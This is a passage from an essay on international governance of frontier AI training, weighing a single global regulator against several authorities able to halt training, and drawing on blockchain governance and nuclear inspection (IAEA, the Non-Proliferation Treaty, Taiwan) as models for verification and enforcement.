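*Taking control* (2023) proposes a single international body, MAGIC, that would ban training above one limit, regulate training above a lower limit, and update both limits as methods improved. The best argument for such a body is that partial success may not be enough. Freezing 42% of the money stolen from Binance was well worth doing even though the rest escaped. But if superintelligence is as dangerous as the institute's researchers believe, stopping 42% of the projects, or even 95%, would only change who builds it first. A single body could also revise limits quickly, and developers could not move to a more lenient regulator.

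People would have a strong incentive to take control of an international body that could stop AI training. Whoever controlled it could exempt their own projects while holding back everyone else's, without breaking its rules. Sun's takeover of Steem likewise followed the network's own voting rules. A single body could also be wrong. Buterin's example is the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air.

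One argument for having several authorities is that neither the United States nor China is likely to trust its security to a body the other might control. The draft treaty therefore lets each country run its own verification and gives both all the information the technical body collects. If one misses a secret data centre, the other may find it. Ostrom's polycentric arrangements have the same advantage.

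How easily someone could capture such an arrangement depends on what each authority can do alone. Buterin's scheme errs towards stopping too often, because capturing one of its three bodies would be enough to switch off the world's industrial AI chips, while protecting a dangerous project from a shutdown would take all three. The draft treaty's inspection rule errs towards stopping too rarely, because a single government's veto could protect a secret project from inspection. A better rule would let either power demand an inspection of the other, up to a yearly limit like the one already in the draft.

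The two approaches can be combined. The technical limits have to be the same everywhere, so it makes sense for one body to set them. Letting several bodies halt training is safer than relying on one, provided that a halt ordered by one soon lapses unless the others agree. This would not satisfy someone who thinks a single failure would be fatal, but the two powers seem unlikely to accept a single authority that could overrule them both.

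### Where nuclear inspection is the closer model

Blockchains are a useful guide to who should be able to trigger an emergency power and when it should lapse, but nuclear inspection is a better guide to verification and enforcement because it deals with governments that have a reason to cheat in secret. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared facilities and uses intelligence from governments to look for undeclared ones, as it did in North Korea and Iran. Like the draft treaty, the system depends on a material that few can produce and that states must account for.

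Taiwan would be essential to any agreement on chips but cannot easily sign one, because China claims the island as its territory. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. Scher and colleagues suggest doing the same for AI.

The nuclear record is less encouraging about countries that refuse to join or later leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and has probably kept down the number of nuclear states. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built weapons, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA cannot punish a country, but it can report one to the UN Security Council, where five states have a veto. Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June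 2025 without the Council's approval, much as the draft AI treaty would let its members act on their own judgement.

The world has survived those failures so far, but the treaty's drafters think it might not survive one superintelligence. AI inspectors would also have a harder job than nuclear inspectors. A bomb needs about as much enriched uranium today as it did in 1970, so nuclear inspectors can keep looking for the same quantities. Unless the ban on research held, better training methods would reduce the number of chips needed, and AI inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller groups of them. A research team with a better training method is also much easier to hide than an enrichment plant.
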